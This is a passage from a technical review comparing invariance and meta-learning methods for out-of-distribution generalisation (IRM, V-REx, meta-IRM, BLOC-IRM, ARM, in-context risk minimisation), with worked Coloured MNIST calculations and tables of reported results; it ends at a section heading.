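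This is useful independent evidence that the algorithm can work on real data with many environments, but not much evidence about IRM. Jiang and colleagues first train a set of decision trees in the ordinary way and use their outputs as fixed features. Meta-IRM then trains only a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features. IRM works by choosing the representation, which here is already fixed. If the provinces have different best classifiers on these features, the method cannot satisfy the IRM condition and can only find a compromise between provinces.

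When Jiang and colleagues split the data at random instead of by year, which removed the change over time, meta-IRM still scored higher than V-REx on the worst province (0.519 against 0.502), and the gap was larger than in the table above. The method therefore seems to help by balancing the provinces, whether or not anything changes between training and test. Results from Hubei, where the pandemic struck first, are some evidence of robustness to change. ERM had nearly the lowest score there in the first half of 2020 and the highest in the second half, when the province was recovering.

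Adding LightMIRM to the company's existing system cut the share of bad debt from 2.09% to 0.73%, but a second model that rejects additional applicants would usually reduce bad debt regardless of how it was trained. LightMIRM also scored higher than full meta-IRM on the 2020 data despite computing the meta-losses less accurately, so solving meta-IRM's objective more exactly evidently did not improve predictions here.

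### Other later work

Later comparisons of IRM methods have not tested meta-IRM in its original setting. Zhang and colleagues did not include it among the seven methods they compared, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* compares its new methods with ERM, IRMv1, BLOC-IRM and a Bayesian version of IRM. That study used a larger network, ResNet-18, on Coloured MNIST. IRMv1 reached 64.7%, the Bayesian version 66.5%, BLOC-IRM 67.2% and the best of the new methods 69.0%. These figures are all below meta-IRM's 70.4%, but a direct comparison is unreliable because the networks differ. In the same study, the IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero late in training, while the new methods had higher penalties and higher test accuracy. Meeting an invariance condition more closely on the training data therefore does not guarantee better accuracy elsewhere.

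Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a similar cross-task step with a penalty on gradient variance. They test it on few-shot image benchmarks. Because the model adapts to labelled examples of each new task and no experiment controls a spurious cue, their results do not bear on whether such a step removes one.

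## What the cross-environment step does that a penalty does not

IRMv1 rewards a classifier that is optimal in every environment, and V-REx rewards equal losses across environments. MLDG, Fish and meta-IRM reward a gradient step on one environment that also lowers the loss on another. These three criteria have different effects on a cue that helps in every training environment but by different amounts, such as colour in Coloured MNIST.

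### Three rewards in one small model

The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST is small enough to solve exactly. As before, the predictor is f = a × shape + b × colour, the loss is half the mean squared error, and c is the correlation between colour and label, 0.6 in environment 1 and 0.8 in environment 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to (a, b) is

(a − 0.5 + 0.5cb, b − c + 0.5ca).

The table gives the quantity that each family of methods looks at, for three predictors.

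| Predictor | Derivative under rescaling (IRMv1) | Gap between the losses (V-REx) | Gradient inner product (MLDG, Fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 0.29 × shape + 0.60 × colour | +0.042, −0.042 | 0.102 | −0.008 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.27 |
| Zero for every image | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.73 |

All three quantities count against the ERM solution, but the inner product favours the shape rule for a different reason. At the shape rule the two gradients are (0, −0.45) and (0, −0.60). Changing the shape weight would not reduce the loss in either environment, while adding colour would reduce it in both, so the inner product of 0.27 comes entirely from colour. Colour also supplies most of the 0.73 at zero weights. A penalty depends on the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas the inner product depends mostly on their having the same sign.

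Making the reward stronger does not fix this. Suppose training minimises R₁ + R₂ − κ g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients and κ sets the strength of the reward. The shape rule gives a lower value than the ERM solution only when κ exceeds 1.13, and by then the null predictor gives a lower value than both. The objective already has no minimum above about κ = 0.74, because the inner product grows with the square of the weights and outgrows the losses. At κ = 0.7, just below that limit, the minimum is still at 0.31 × shape + 0.61 × colour. When Shi and colleagues optimised the inner product directly, they normalised it to avoid exploding gradients, a problem this calculation would lead us to expect.

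### What remains when the inner step shrinks

Meta-IRM combines a cross-environment step with a term for the spread of the meta-losses, and letting the step size α go to zero separates the two. The trial-updated model θ′ᵢ then becomes θ itself. With m training environments, the meta-loss Mᵢ becomes the sum of the ordinary losses in all environments except i, which is the total loss minus Rᵢ. Subtracting each Rᵢ from the same total leaves their spread unchanged, so the objective becomes

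(m − 1) Σᵢ Rᵢ(θ) + λ · SD(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where SD is the standard deviation. This is ERM plus a penalty on unequal losses, the same form as the square-root version of V-REx that Xie and colleagues proposed. For small α, the inner step changes the sum of the meta-losses by −α times the sum of gᵢ·gⱼ over all ordered pairs of different environments, plus terms of order α².

Bae and colleagues distinguish their method, meta-IRM, from V-REx partly by the size of the penalty coefficient. They argue that V-REx depends on a large coefficient, whereas meta-IRM normally needs only a very small one because most of the effect comes from the two-level optimisation. The smaller coefficient may instead come from penalising the standard deviation of the losses rather than their variance. In the two-bit model, a variance penalty needs λ near 120 to score the shape rule above the ERM solution, while a standard-deviation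 penalty needs λ near 6. The square root of a small variance is larger than the variance itself, so the coefficient can be about twenty times smaller without an inner step.

The inner step also has no effect when the gradient is zero in every environment. All the inner products are then zero, each trial update leaves the model unchanged, and the gradient of each meta-loss is zero too. Similarly, *Sharp-MAML* (2022) proves that for ordinary MAML on a single task, a local minimum of the plain loss is also a local minimum of the loss after the inner step, which can have further minima. The cross-environment step therefore does not move a predictor that is optimal in every training environment, even if that predictor uses a cue that will fail at test.

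### Equal curvature gives back ERM

There is a stronger result for quadratic losses. Suppose two environments have losses

Rᵢ(θ) = ½(θ − θᵢ)ᵀH(θ − θᵢ) + kᵢ,

where θᵢ is the best setting of the weights in environment i, kᵢ is the lowest loss attainable there, and H is a positive definite matrix of second derivatives that both environments share. ERM picks the midpoint, m = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. Let x = θ − m be the distance from it and let d = (θ₁ − θ₂)/2. After an inner step on one environment, the distance to the other environment's optimum is

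θ′₁ − θ₂ = (I − αH)x + (I + αH)d,
θ′₂ − θ₁ = (I − αH)x − (I + αH)d.

Call the first term on the right u and the second v. The sum of the two meta-losses is

½(u + v)ᵀH(u + v) + ½(u − v)ᵀH(u − v) + k₁ + k₂ = uᵀHu + vᵀHv + k₁ + k₂.

The cross terms cancel, and only uᵀHu depends on θ. It is smallest when (I − αH)x = 0, which means x = 0 unless α is the reciprocal of one of H's eigenvalues. So the cross-environment objective has the same minimiser as ERM. Taking K inner steps replaces I − αH with its K-th power and changes v, but the cross terms still cancel. Adding the ordinary losses, as MLDG does, also leaves the minimiser unchanged if both environments take both roles equally often, since together those losses have the same minimiser.

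*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) shows that in linear regression, the ordinary MAML solution is a weighted average of the tasks' separate optima. The weights depend on Σᵢ(I − αΣᵢ)², where Σᵢ is the curvature of task i. Tasks on which gradient descent converges slowly get relatively more weight than in ordinary training. If all tasks have the same curvature, the weights are equal and MAML returns the same solution as ordinary training.

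Different environments can have equal curvature. For squared loss and a linear model, H depends only on how the input cues vary together, not on the labels. In the two-bit model, shape and colour disagree on 35% of images in environment 1 and 30% in environment 2. If environment 2 is changed so that colour is still wrong 10% of the time, but never on an image where shape is also wrong, the cues disagree 35% of the time in both environments and the curvatures are identical. ERM and the cross-environment objective then both arrive at 0.32 × shape + 0.60 × colour. Shape is still right 75% of the time in both environments, and the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties can both vanish only if the colour weight is zero. With a large enough λ, the penalties still lead to the shape rule, but the inner step no longer affects the solution.

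This also means that the conflict between the gradients at the ERM solution helps only if moving the weights would reduce it. At that solution g₂ = −g₁, so the gradients' inner product increases fastest in the direction (H₂ − H₁)g₁, which is zero when the curvatures match. In the original two-bit problem this direction is about (0.009, −0.003). It raises the shape weight and lowers the colour weight, as desired, but this depends on the correlation between the cues, which happens to be stronger where colour is more reliable.

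### The solutions compared

The exact solutions for the original two-bit problem follow. The cross-environment objective here is the sum of the meta-losses, without meta-IRM's standard-deviation term.

| Objective | Shape weight | Colour weight | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.985 | 10% |
| Cross-environment step, α = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.976 | 10% |
| ERM plus standard-deviation penalty, λ = 6 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 75% |
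| ERM plus standard-deviation penalty, λ = 14 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 75% |
| IRMv1, λ = 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 75% |

A step size of 0.5 takes the weights at least 30% of the way to an environment's optimum in every direction, but it moves the solution by only 0.02. MLDG with β = 1 moves the solution less, to 0.295 and 0.596, because it keeps the ordinary losses in the objective.

The standard-deviation penalty has a simple interpretation. As long as the loss is higher in environment 1, the penalised objective equals

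(1 + λ/2)R₁ + (1 − λ/2)R₂,

which gives environment 2 a negative weight once λ exceeds 2. This is the same extrapolation that motivated V-REx. Its effect is to train on an imaginary environment in which the correlation between colour and label is 0.7 − 0.05λ. At λ = 4 that correlation is 0.5, the same as for shape, and the two weights are equal. At λ = 14 it is zero and colour drops out. Raising λ further does no harm, because a negative colour weight would make environment 2 the one with the higher loss and reverse the sign of the penalty.

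IRMv1 scores the shape rule above the ERM solution only when λ reaches about 87, and no finite λ removes colour completely. Its penalty is a square, so it is almost flat near zero, while the loss falls steadily as a little colour is added. The V-REx variance penalty has the same property. Bae and colleagues' use of the standard deviation was a good choice in this respect, regardless of the inner step.

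### Cues that occur in only one environment

The comparison so far favours the penalties, because they were designed for cues like colour. Shi and colleagues' four-feature problem suits them less well, because each spurious feature is on in only one training environment. A classifier that uses both spurious features alongside the invariant one can be optimal in both environments at once, since the weight on a feature that is always off makes no difference. Such a classifier satisfies the IRM condition. Its V-REx penalty is also zero, because the two environments are mirror images and have equal losses.

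The inner product does separate these cues. With the usual classification loss and all weights at zero, the invariant feature contributes 0.032 to it, while the spurious features contribute zero because each has a zero gradient in one of the environments. Gradient agreement therefore rejects cues that differ between environments more readily than shared cues that vary only in strength. The penalties do the reverse, at least in these two examples.

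Even in this favourable case, the cross-environment step has no effect once the classifier is optimal in both environments, because all the gradients, and so their inner product, are zero. Shi and colleagues note that an earlier method, IGA, which penalises the variance of the gradients between environments, becomes identical to ERM in this situation. They argue that their own objective favours other solutions as long as the gradients are aligned. This can happen only where the gradients are not zero, which means the model has not finished fitting. Their published weights are consistent with this reading, since Fish ranks the features better than ERM does, but its weights are so small that the classifier is still unsure of examples it could predict with confidence.

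The two-bit figures are not a reliable guide to neural networks. A network's curvature changes during training and can differ greatly between environments, while the equal-curvature proof assumes neither happens. A network also has many minima, so a small change early in training can decide which one it reaches, whereas every method approaches the same solution in the two-bit problem. Taking several inner steps or one very large step can also matter, and early stopping may preserve a preference that full training would remove. Even without its standard-deviation term, meta-IRM did far better than ERM on the reversed colours, and a small step in a quadratic model cannot account for a gain of that size. The model does show that the cross-environment step alone does not guarantee invariance, so where the step works, something about the curvature, the training path or the kind of cue must be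 helping.

A penalty can stay low even when a network relies on cues that don't hold across environments. In Bae and colleagues' tests with less data, the IRMv1 penalty stayed close to zero even as accuracy on the reversed colours fell. A network that fits its training examples closely can have small gradients and similar losses in every environment, whichever cues it uses.

### BLOC-IRM, a hybrid

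BLOC-IRM, the 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, combines a trial update for each environment with a gradient penalty. It grew out of IRM-Game, an earlier method that averages the predictions of separate classifiers instead of the classifiers themselves. With representation Φ and shared classifier w, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Hold Φ fixed and take one gradient step on the classifier for each environment, w̃ₑ = w − η∇_w Rₑ(w∘Φ).
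2. Average the results, w* = (1/m) Σₑ w̃ₑ, and use w* as the new shared classifier.
3. Update Φ by gradient descent on Σₑ [Rₑ(w*∘Φ) + γ‖∇_w Rₑ(w*∘Φ)‖²].

The third step differentiates through the first two, so the update to Φ accounts for how the classifiers change with the representation. Meta-IRM also differentiates through its trial updates, but it applies those updates to all the weights and never merges the resulting models.

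The two-bit model shows why the penalty is still needed. If Φ keeps only colour, the average of the two environments' best classifiers is 0.7. The two losses at 0.7 sum to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, so averaging alone would select colour. The gradients with respect to w are +0.1 and −0.1 in the two environments, so their squares sum to 0.02. Any γ above 12 would therefore select shape instead, and Zhang and colleagues set γ to a million.

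They also report results for IRMv0, which trains a shared classifier with the same kind of penalty but without separate updates for each environment. Comparing the two methods shows roughly how much the separate updates add. The figures are average accuracies over several test environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv0 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 41.1% | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR images paired with digits | 40.4% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
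| CelebA, smiling or not | 72.4% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |

On the first two datasets, where the researchers planted the spurious cue, the penalty accounts for about 20 points and the separate updates for fewer than four. On the other three, IRMv0 does no better than ERM, and the separate updates bring BLOC-IRM slightly above ERM. The updates therefore seem to help, by 0.9 to 3.6 points, but IRMv0 and BLOC-IRM also train their classifiers differently, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

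BLOC-IRM trains w, so in principle it reopens the rescaling loophole that IRMv1 closes by fixing w at 1. In practice, the loophole may be hard to exploit because BLOC-IRM takes only one small classifier step per iteration.

The gradient-length variant of MLDG, an older hybrid, penalises the wrong gradient. Li and colleagues found that it needs a good starting point, and started it from a model trained on the pooled data. It penalises the gradient on all the weights, including any on cues the model should ignore. The shape rule has a non-zero gradient on the colour weight, so the penalty counts against the predictor that an invariance method is looking for. BLOC-IRM and IRMv1 avoid this problem by measuring only the classifier's gradient, since the representation can discard colour before it reaches the classifier.

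### Theory of gradient alignment

The choice of weights matters just as much for theorems linking gradient alignment to invariance. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves that, for a family of environments defined by a causal model, a predictor that is invariant in a strong sense has the same loss gradient in every environment. A training method needs the converse, but the paper says only that matching gradients would encourage invariance. The two-bit problem must fall outside that family, since the shape rule's gradients differ between environments.

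Cheng and colleagues define invariance and gradient disagreement separately. A predictor is invariant if its loss is equal in all environments. Gradient disagreement is the average squared distance between each environment's gradient and the mean gradient. By these definitions, the shape rule is invariant but has a disagreement of 0.0056. Disagreement reaches zero only at f = 2 × shape, an overconfident rule whose loss is 1.5 in both environments. Penalising disagreement in this problem would therefore push the colour weight towards zero but also inflate the shape weight. In the variant with equal curvature, disagreement is 0.01 for every predictor, so penalising it would change nothing.

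The most general result comes from Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, who treat IRM, gradient matching and the matching of second derivatives as cases of one method. Their theory bounds a quantity called the transfer measure: the most by which a predictor's excess loss on the target, compared with the best attainable there, can exceed its excess loss on the training environments. Suppose some θ* is optimal in every training environment. For predictors whose loss is close to that of θ* in all of them, the bound is

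½ δ · maxᵢⱼ ‖Hᵢ(θ*) − Hⱼ(θ*)‖ + smaller terms,

where δ is proportional to how much worse than θ* the predictor may be. The gradients do not appear, because they are all zero at θ*. What remains is the difference in curvature, which gives methods such as Fishr a rationale that first-order matching lacks. When no common optimum exists, differences between the gradients matter as well.

The bound requires losses that are strongly convex in the classifier's weights, which is reasonable for a final layer with some regularisation. It also assumes that the target is a mixture of the training environments, which is much harder to accept for spurious correlations. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate almost any smooth distribution, but that does not make a given test set a mixture of the few environments a researcher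 has. No mixture of the two Coloured MNIST training sets comes close to the test set. Reaching it takes a negative weight, as in V-REx, and the theorem does not cover negative weights.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) assumes that all environments come from one distribution of environments. Under that assumption, it links gradient alignment to generalisation from the training environments, and representation alignment to lower variance of the risk across test environments. On this account, aligning gradients is only half of what is needed. None of the four works shows that raising the gradient inner product leads to an invariant predictor, and the equal-curvature proof shows that no such theorem can hold without further assumptions.

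### What each method costs

The methods also differ in how much computation they need for one update. With m training environments, the main work is as follows.

| Method | Main work per update |
|---|---|
| V-REx | m losses and their gradients, as in ERM |
| IRMv1 | The same, plus second derivatives that involve a single scalar |
| Fish | m gradients, computed one after another |
| MLDG | One inner step and one meta-loss, with second derivatives for all the weights |
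| BLOC-IRM | m inner steps on the classifier, with second derivatives through those steps and the penalty |
| Meta-IRM | m inner steps and m(m − 1) meta-losses, with second derivatives for all the weights |

Shi and colleagues point out that the sum of the inner products over all pairs of environments takes only m gradients to compute, because it equals ‖Σgᵢ‖² − Σ‖gᵢ‖² up to a constant factor. Differentiating the sum is the computationally demanding part. Meta-IRM cannot use this identity because it evaluates each updated model separately on the other environments.

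In *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary MAML with a first-order version that omits second derivatives. On one few-shot image task, the first-order version took 4.3 minutes and reached 46.4% accuracy, while the full version took 15.5 minutes and reached 48.8%. On an easier task with handwritten characters, the times were 2.7 and 4.7 minutes. Adding inner steps increases memory use as well as time, because the usual way of differentiating through them stores the weights from every step.

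Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only the final classifier, where they can write the gradients and second derivatives as explicit formulas and so avoid repeated backpropagation. They offer one version that is faster and another that uses less memory. V-REx still needs less computation than any of these methods.

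## Adapting to a new environment instead of fixing one predictor

The methods described so far look for one predictor to use in every environment. In Coloured MNIST, the best such predictor uses shape and is 75% accurate at test, but a model that adapted to the reversed colours could predict label 0 for red digits and reach 90%. Another family of meta-learning methods aims for this higher accuracy by training a model to adjust its predictions to each new environment. Ordinary MAML does this with labelled examples, while most of the methods below use only unlabelled inputs.

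### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, shape and colour point to the same label on 65% and 70% of images in the two training environments, but on only 30% at test. If shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and the two cues make their errors independently, then the share of images on which colour is right is

2 × (agreement rate) − 0.5.

An agreement rate of 30% therefore means colour is right 10% of the time, and we can work this out without labelling any test images. With 25 test images, checking whether the cues disagree on more than half of them gives the right direction about 98% of the time. A single image is much less informative, because the cues also disagree on about a third of training images.

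*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) turns this idea into a general method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). A classifier that uses only the stable feature first gives each test image a provisional label Ŷ, drawn at random according to its predicted probabilities. A second classifier learns to predict Ŷ from the spurious feature. Since many provisional labels are wrong, SFB then corrects the result:

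P(Y = 1 | colour) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels on the two classes. In the two-bit problem both are 0.625. Red test images get the provisional label 1 40% of the time, and the formula turns this into the correct figure of 10%. The last step combines the evidence from shape and colour. On Coloured MNIST, SFB was 70.6% accurate before adapting and 88.1% after, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test images.

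The formula is exact if the stable feature predicts the label at least a little and is independent of the spurious feature within each class. Without independence, it may be impossible to tell from unlabelled inputs which class each value of the spurious cue indicates. If shape and colour agree on 65% of images, colour could be right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time, depending on how often both cues are wrong together. If colour were the only cue, unlabelled images would not help at all, since half of them are red in every environment. SFB still reached 88.6% on an artificial dataset that breaks the independence condition, possibly because the dependence was weak at test time.

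SFB also needs a stable predictor to start from, so it builds on invariance methods such as IRM. Entropy minimisation is a simpler approach that adjusts a model to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident, whichever cue they rely on. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) reports that this raised accuracy by 9% on a ten-class version of Coloured MNIST when colour matched the label 95% of the time in training. At 97%, the starting model relied more on colour, and adaptation lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found a similar decline on Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water.

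### Adaptive risk minimisation

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train the adjustment procedure along with the predictor. Their method, ARM, needs labelled training data sorted by environment and, at test, a batch of K unlabelled inputs from the new environment. Let g be the predictor, with parameters θ, and h the adaptation procedure, with parameters φ. Each training iteration goes as follows:

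1. Pick an environment and draw K labelled examples from it.
2. Compute adapted parameters from the inputs alone, θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ).
3. Use the labels to measure the average loss of g with parameters θ′ on the same K examples, and change θ and φ to reduce it.

MLDG scores the updated model on a different environment to discourage specialisation, whereas ARM scores it on the same environment because the model is meant to specialise. ARM can use the same examples for adaptation and scoring because the adaptation step doesn't use their labels.

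Zhang and colleagues tried several forms of h. In ARM-CML, a second network converts each input into a vector, and the predictor receives the average of these vectors as an extra input. ARM-BN uses only the current batch to recalculate the averages and variances that normalise the network's internal signals. ARM-LL takes a gradient step on a learned loss computed without labels.

The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment. The environments are angles of rotation in rotated MNIST, writers in FEMNIST (handwritten characters), and types and severities of image corruption in the other two datasets.

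| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| Normalisation adapted only at test | 75.1% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 23.9% |
| ARM-BN | 82.8% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 27.7% |
| ARM-CML with environments mixed in training batches | 78.2% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| ARM-CML | 88.7% | 67.8% | 67.7% | 21.4% |

Adapting the normalisation helps even if the model wasn't trained to do so, but including the adaptation in training adds another four to nine points. Mixing environments within training batches removes much of ARM-CML's advantage, so the model seems to learn something from batches that each come from a single environment.

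These datasets suit adaptation because the inputs contain information about how to label them. One writer's "a" can look like another's "2", and an ARM model misclassified such a character when it had two unlabelled examples to adapt to, but classified it correctly when it had 50 from the same writer. When inputs arrived one at a time, ARM-CML and ARM-BN came close to their full accuracy within 10 images on rotated MNIST and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C. But Zhang and colleagues note that a batch of inputs does not help in the worst case, where the distribution of inputs varies independently of how inputs relate to labels.

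ARM-CML also beat every other method on Coloured MNIST in the benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does so by using colour differently in different environments. This is possible in principle, but the benchmark holds out each of the three colour settings in turn, so a higher average does not show that ARM-CML succeeds on the reversed one. When the reversed setting is held out, colour is helpful in both training environments, so training does not teach the model to reverse its use of colour when the agreement rate falls to 30%. SFB can derive this reversal from its formula, but ARM has to learn it from examples, and its own experiments mostly used tens or hundreds of training environments rather than two.

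### In-context risk minimisation

Large language models can adapt to examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, use it for domain generalisation. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), draws a sequence of examples from one training environment at a time and trains a transformer h to minimise

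Σⱼ ℓ(h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ).

ICRM predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs. Labels are used in the loss but not in the context, so at test time the model needs only a stream of unlabelled inputs. ARM-CML compresses the batch into one average, whereas ICRM can attend to individual earlier inputs.

Context can also make an otherwise varying relation invariant. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, y = αx₁ + βμ₂ + noise, where μ₂ is the average of x₂ in the current environment. A fixed linear predictor does not have μ₂ as an input, so it uses x₂ as a substitute, and if x₁ and x₂ are correlated, it also gets the coefficient of x₁ wrong. A model that can estimate μ₂ from earlier inputs can use the same α and β in every environment.

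In theory, ICRM without context behaves like ERM, and with a long enough context from a training environment it approaches the best predictor for that environment, provided the inputs reveal the relevant differences. The guarantee for new environments assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution. Unlabelled inputs then show where the two classes lie but not which is which, so the theorem requires the new environment to be closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped.

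The experiments measured average accuracy in new environments. ICRM-Mix is a control that mixes environments within each training sequence.

| Dataset | ERM | ARM, 100 inputs | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | ICRM-Mix, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 59.7% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
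| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The largest gain over ERM, on Camelyon17, does not come from adapting at test time, because ICRM is most accurate there with no context. Most of the gain on Tiny ImageNet-C also appears without context, and ICRM-Mix does about as well as ICRM on both datasets. Gupta and colleagues attribute these gains to better features learned during training. The architecture alone cannot explain them, since the same transformer trained without context scored only 50.1% on Camelyon17. But ERM may be a weak baseline on that dataset, as *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that all the methods it compared performed similarly there after proper tuning.

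FEMNIST gives much better evidence of adaptation. Context adds nine points, and nearly all of ICRM's advantage over ERM disappears when training sequences mix writers. Under the criterion in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), context helps only if a single input does not already identify the environment. The paper also finds that telling similar environments apart takes more inputs.

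None of the four datasets contains a planted cue whose correlation with the label reverses at test. Gupta and colleagues warn that in-context learners might pick up harmful spurious correlations that predict well in some environments.

### Shortcuts in labelled examples

That danger is greater when the context includes labels, because a shortcut that works throughout the context looks like a good rule. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training could prevent a model from relying on such shortcuts. They trained a transformer on sequences of up to 512 labelled Waterbirds images, represented by the outputs of a frozen image network. With the usual training, the model memorised the task and did not use the context.

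Two changes fixed this. The researchers shuffled the order of the image features differently for each sequence, so the model could not rely on memorisation and had to learn from the context. They also kept the correlation between bird and background in the context but removed it from the images the model had to classify. This second change requires background labels during training. It resembles the cross-environment step in MLDG, with the context in place of the inner step and the new images in place of the held-out environment. The resulting model beat ERM on Waterbirds at almost every context length. When trained on Waterbirds-severe, a version with a much stronger background signal, it beat ERM on that version at every length.

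However, the model had learned to ignore one particular shortcut. On the severe version of Waterbirds, the model trained on the ordinary version was right whenever the background matched the bird and never when it didn't. When the task was to classify backgrounds instead, with bird type as the shortcut, its accuracy in the worst group was 9.3%.

Harutyunyan and colleagues then trained on four million sequences built from pairs of 191 animal and plant categories. They created a different shortcut for each sequence by copying some features from one category into a minority of examples of the other. This model handled new categories with almost no sign of relying on the shortcuts, and it beat ERM on Waterbirds without having trained on it. It failed completely on Waterbirds-severe, which adds a background signal as large as the image features typically are. The model coped with signals up to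 about 40% of that size. Training on many tasks can therefore teach a model to ignore unfamiliar shortcuts, but only ones similar enough to those in training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds a similar limit in theory, where errors grow as test tasks become less likely under the training distribution. Training on more unusual tasks reduces this problem but worsens performance on typical tasks.

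Training on many tasks is not enough if none of them penalises shortcuts. In *Entangled by Design*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN, a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. They generated data in which a hidden factor linked a site-specific artefact, such as an equipment error, to the outcome. They then measured how much predictions changed when they replaced the artefact, and divided this by the change when they replaced the causal signal. With a strong artefact and a weak causal signal, this ratio was 5.8 for TabPFN and 3.6 for a simple linear learner.

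More context did not help. When the artefact was strong, increasing the context from 16 to 512 examples raised the linear learner's ratio from 2.0 to 3.5, and TabPFN showed the same pattern. More examples let a learner estimate the correlations in the context more precisely, including the misleading one.

Vlontzos and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the context. Taking equal numbers of examples from each site lowered TabPFN's ratio to 2.2 and its error at new sites from 3.49 to 3.18. Adding copies of the examples with artefacts swapped in from another site lowered the ratio to 0.07 but raised the error slightly, to 3.54. In a test on real cell data with an added confounding effect, swapping raised the error from 1.74 to 9.12. A model can stop relying on a spurious cue and still predict badly, here because the altered examples did not resemble real data from any site.

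### Speed of adaptation as evidence about causes

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) treat the speed at which a model adapts as evidence about which variable causes which. Suppose A causes B, and each can take N values. One model learns P(A) and P(B | A), and the other learns P(B) and P(A | B). With plenty of data from one environment, both fit equally well. If an intervention then changes P(A) but leaves P(B | A) alone, the first model has to relearn only N − 1 numbers (9 if N = 10). The second has to relearn N² − 1 (99 if N = 10), because both of its parts have changed.

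The method gives each model a short run of examples from the changed distribution and lets it update as it goes. If L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to these examples along the way, and s is the current belief that A causes B, the meta-transfer objective is to minimise

−log[s·L₁ + (1 − s)·L₂].

Gradient descent on s moves the belief towards the model that adapted faster. In simulations with N = 10, the correct model adapted faster, and the difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data both models fit the new distribution, so long runs add little information about which model is correct.

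Le Priol and Bengio (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, confirmed that the correct model has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause, but found cases where the wrong model adapts faster when the intervention is on the effect. Adaptation speed alone is therefore not a reliable guide to causal direction.

On Coloured MNIST, a model that predicts colour from label and one that predicts label from colour adapt equally fast, so the speed of adaptation doesn't show which variable is the cause. The label causes the colour, and the environments differ in how reliably it does so. But both labels and both colours are equally common, so swapping label and colour leaves their joint distribution unchanged in every environment. Both models therefore have to relearn the same probabilities.

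## Where environments come from and how many are needed

Both methods that look for one fixed predictor and methods that adapt take as input a division of the training data into environments, and this division can determine the outcome before training starts. The table shows four ways to divide the pooled training images of Coloured MNIST into two groups, assuming that errors in predicting the label from shape are independent of errors in predicting it from colour.

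| Way of dividing the images | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Cue that looks invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original environments | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | Shape |
| At random | 75%, 75% | 85%, 85% | Both |
| By whether colour matches the label | 75%, 75% | 100%, 0% | Shape |
| By whether shape matches the label | 100%, 0% | 85%, 85% | Colour |

With the last division, an invariance method would discard shape and keep colour, and nothing in the two groups would count against that choice.

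The original environments work because their makers varied the cue that later fails. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the training environments vary something else. X₁ and X₂ cause Y, Y causes X₃ and X₄, and every noise term has variance 1. The two training environments differ only in the average of X₁. In the target environment, the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each gain a constant t.

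Y has the same relation to the four variables in both training environments, so IRM and V-REx return the ordinary regression on all of them. Its squared error in the target is 1/3 + t²/9, which grows without limit. A regression on X₁, X₂ and X₄ would have an error of 1/2 whatever t is, but nothing in the training data indicates that X₃ should be left out. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because it returns X₁ alone and the shift in X₂ then makes its predictions inaccurate.

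### Dividing the data by a model's mistakes

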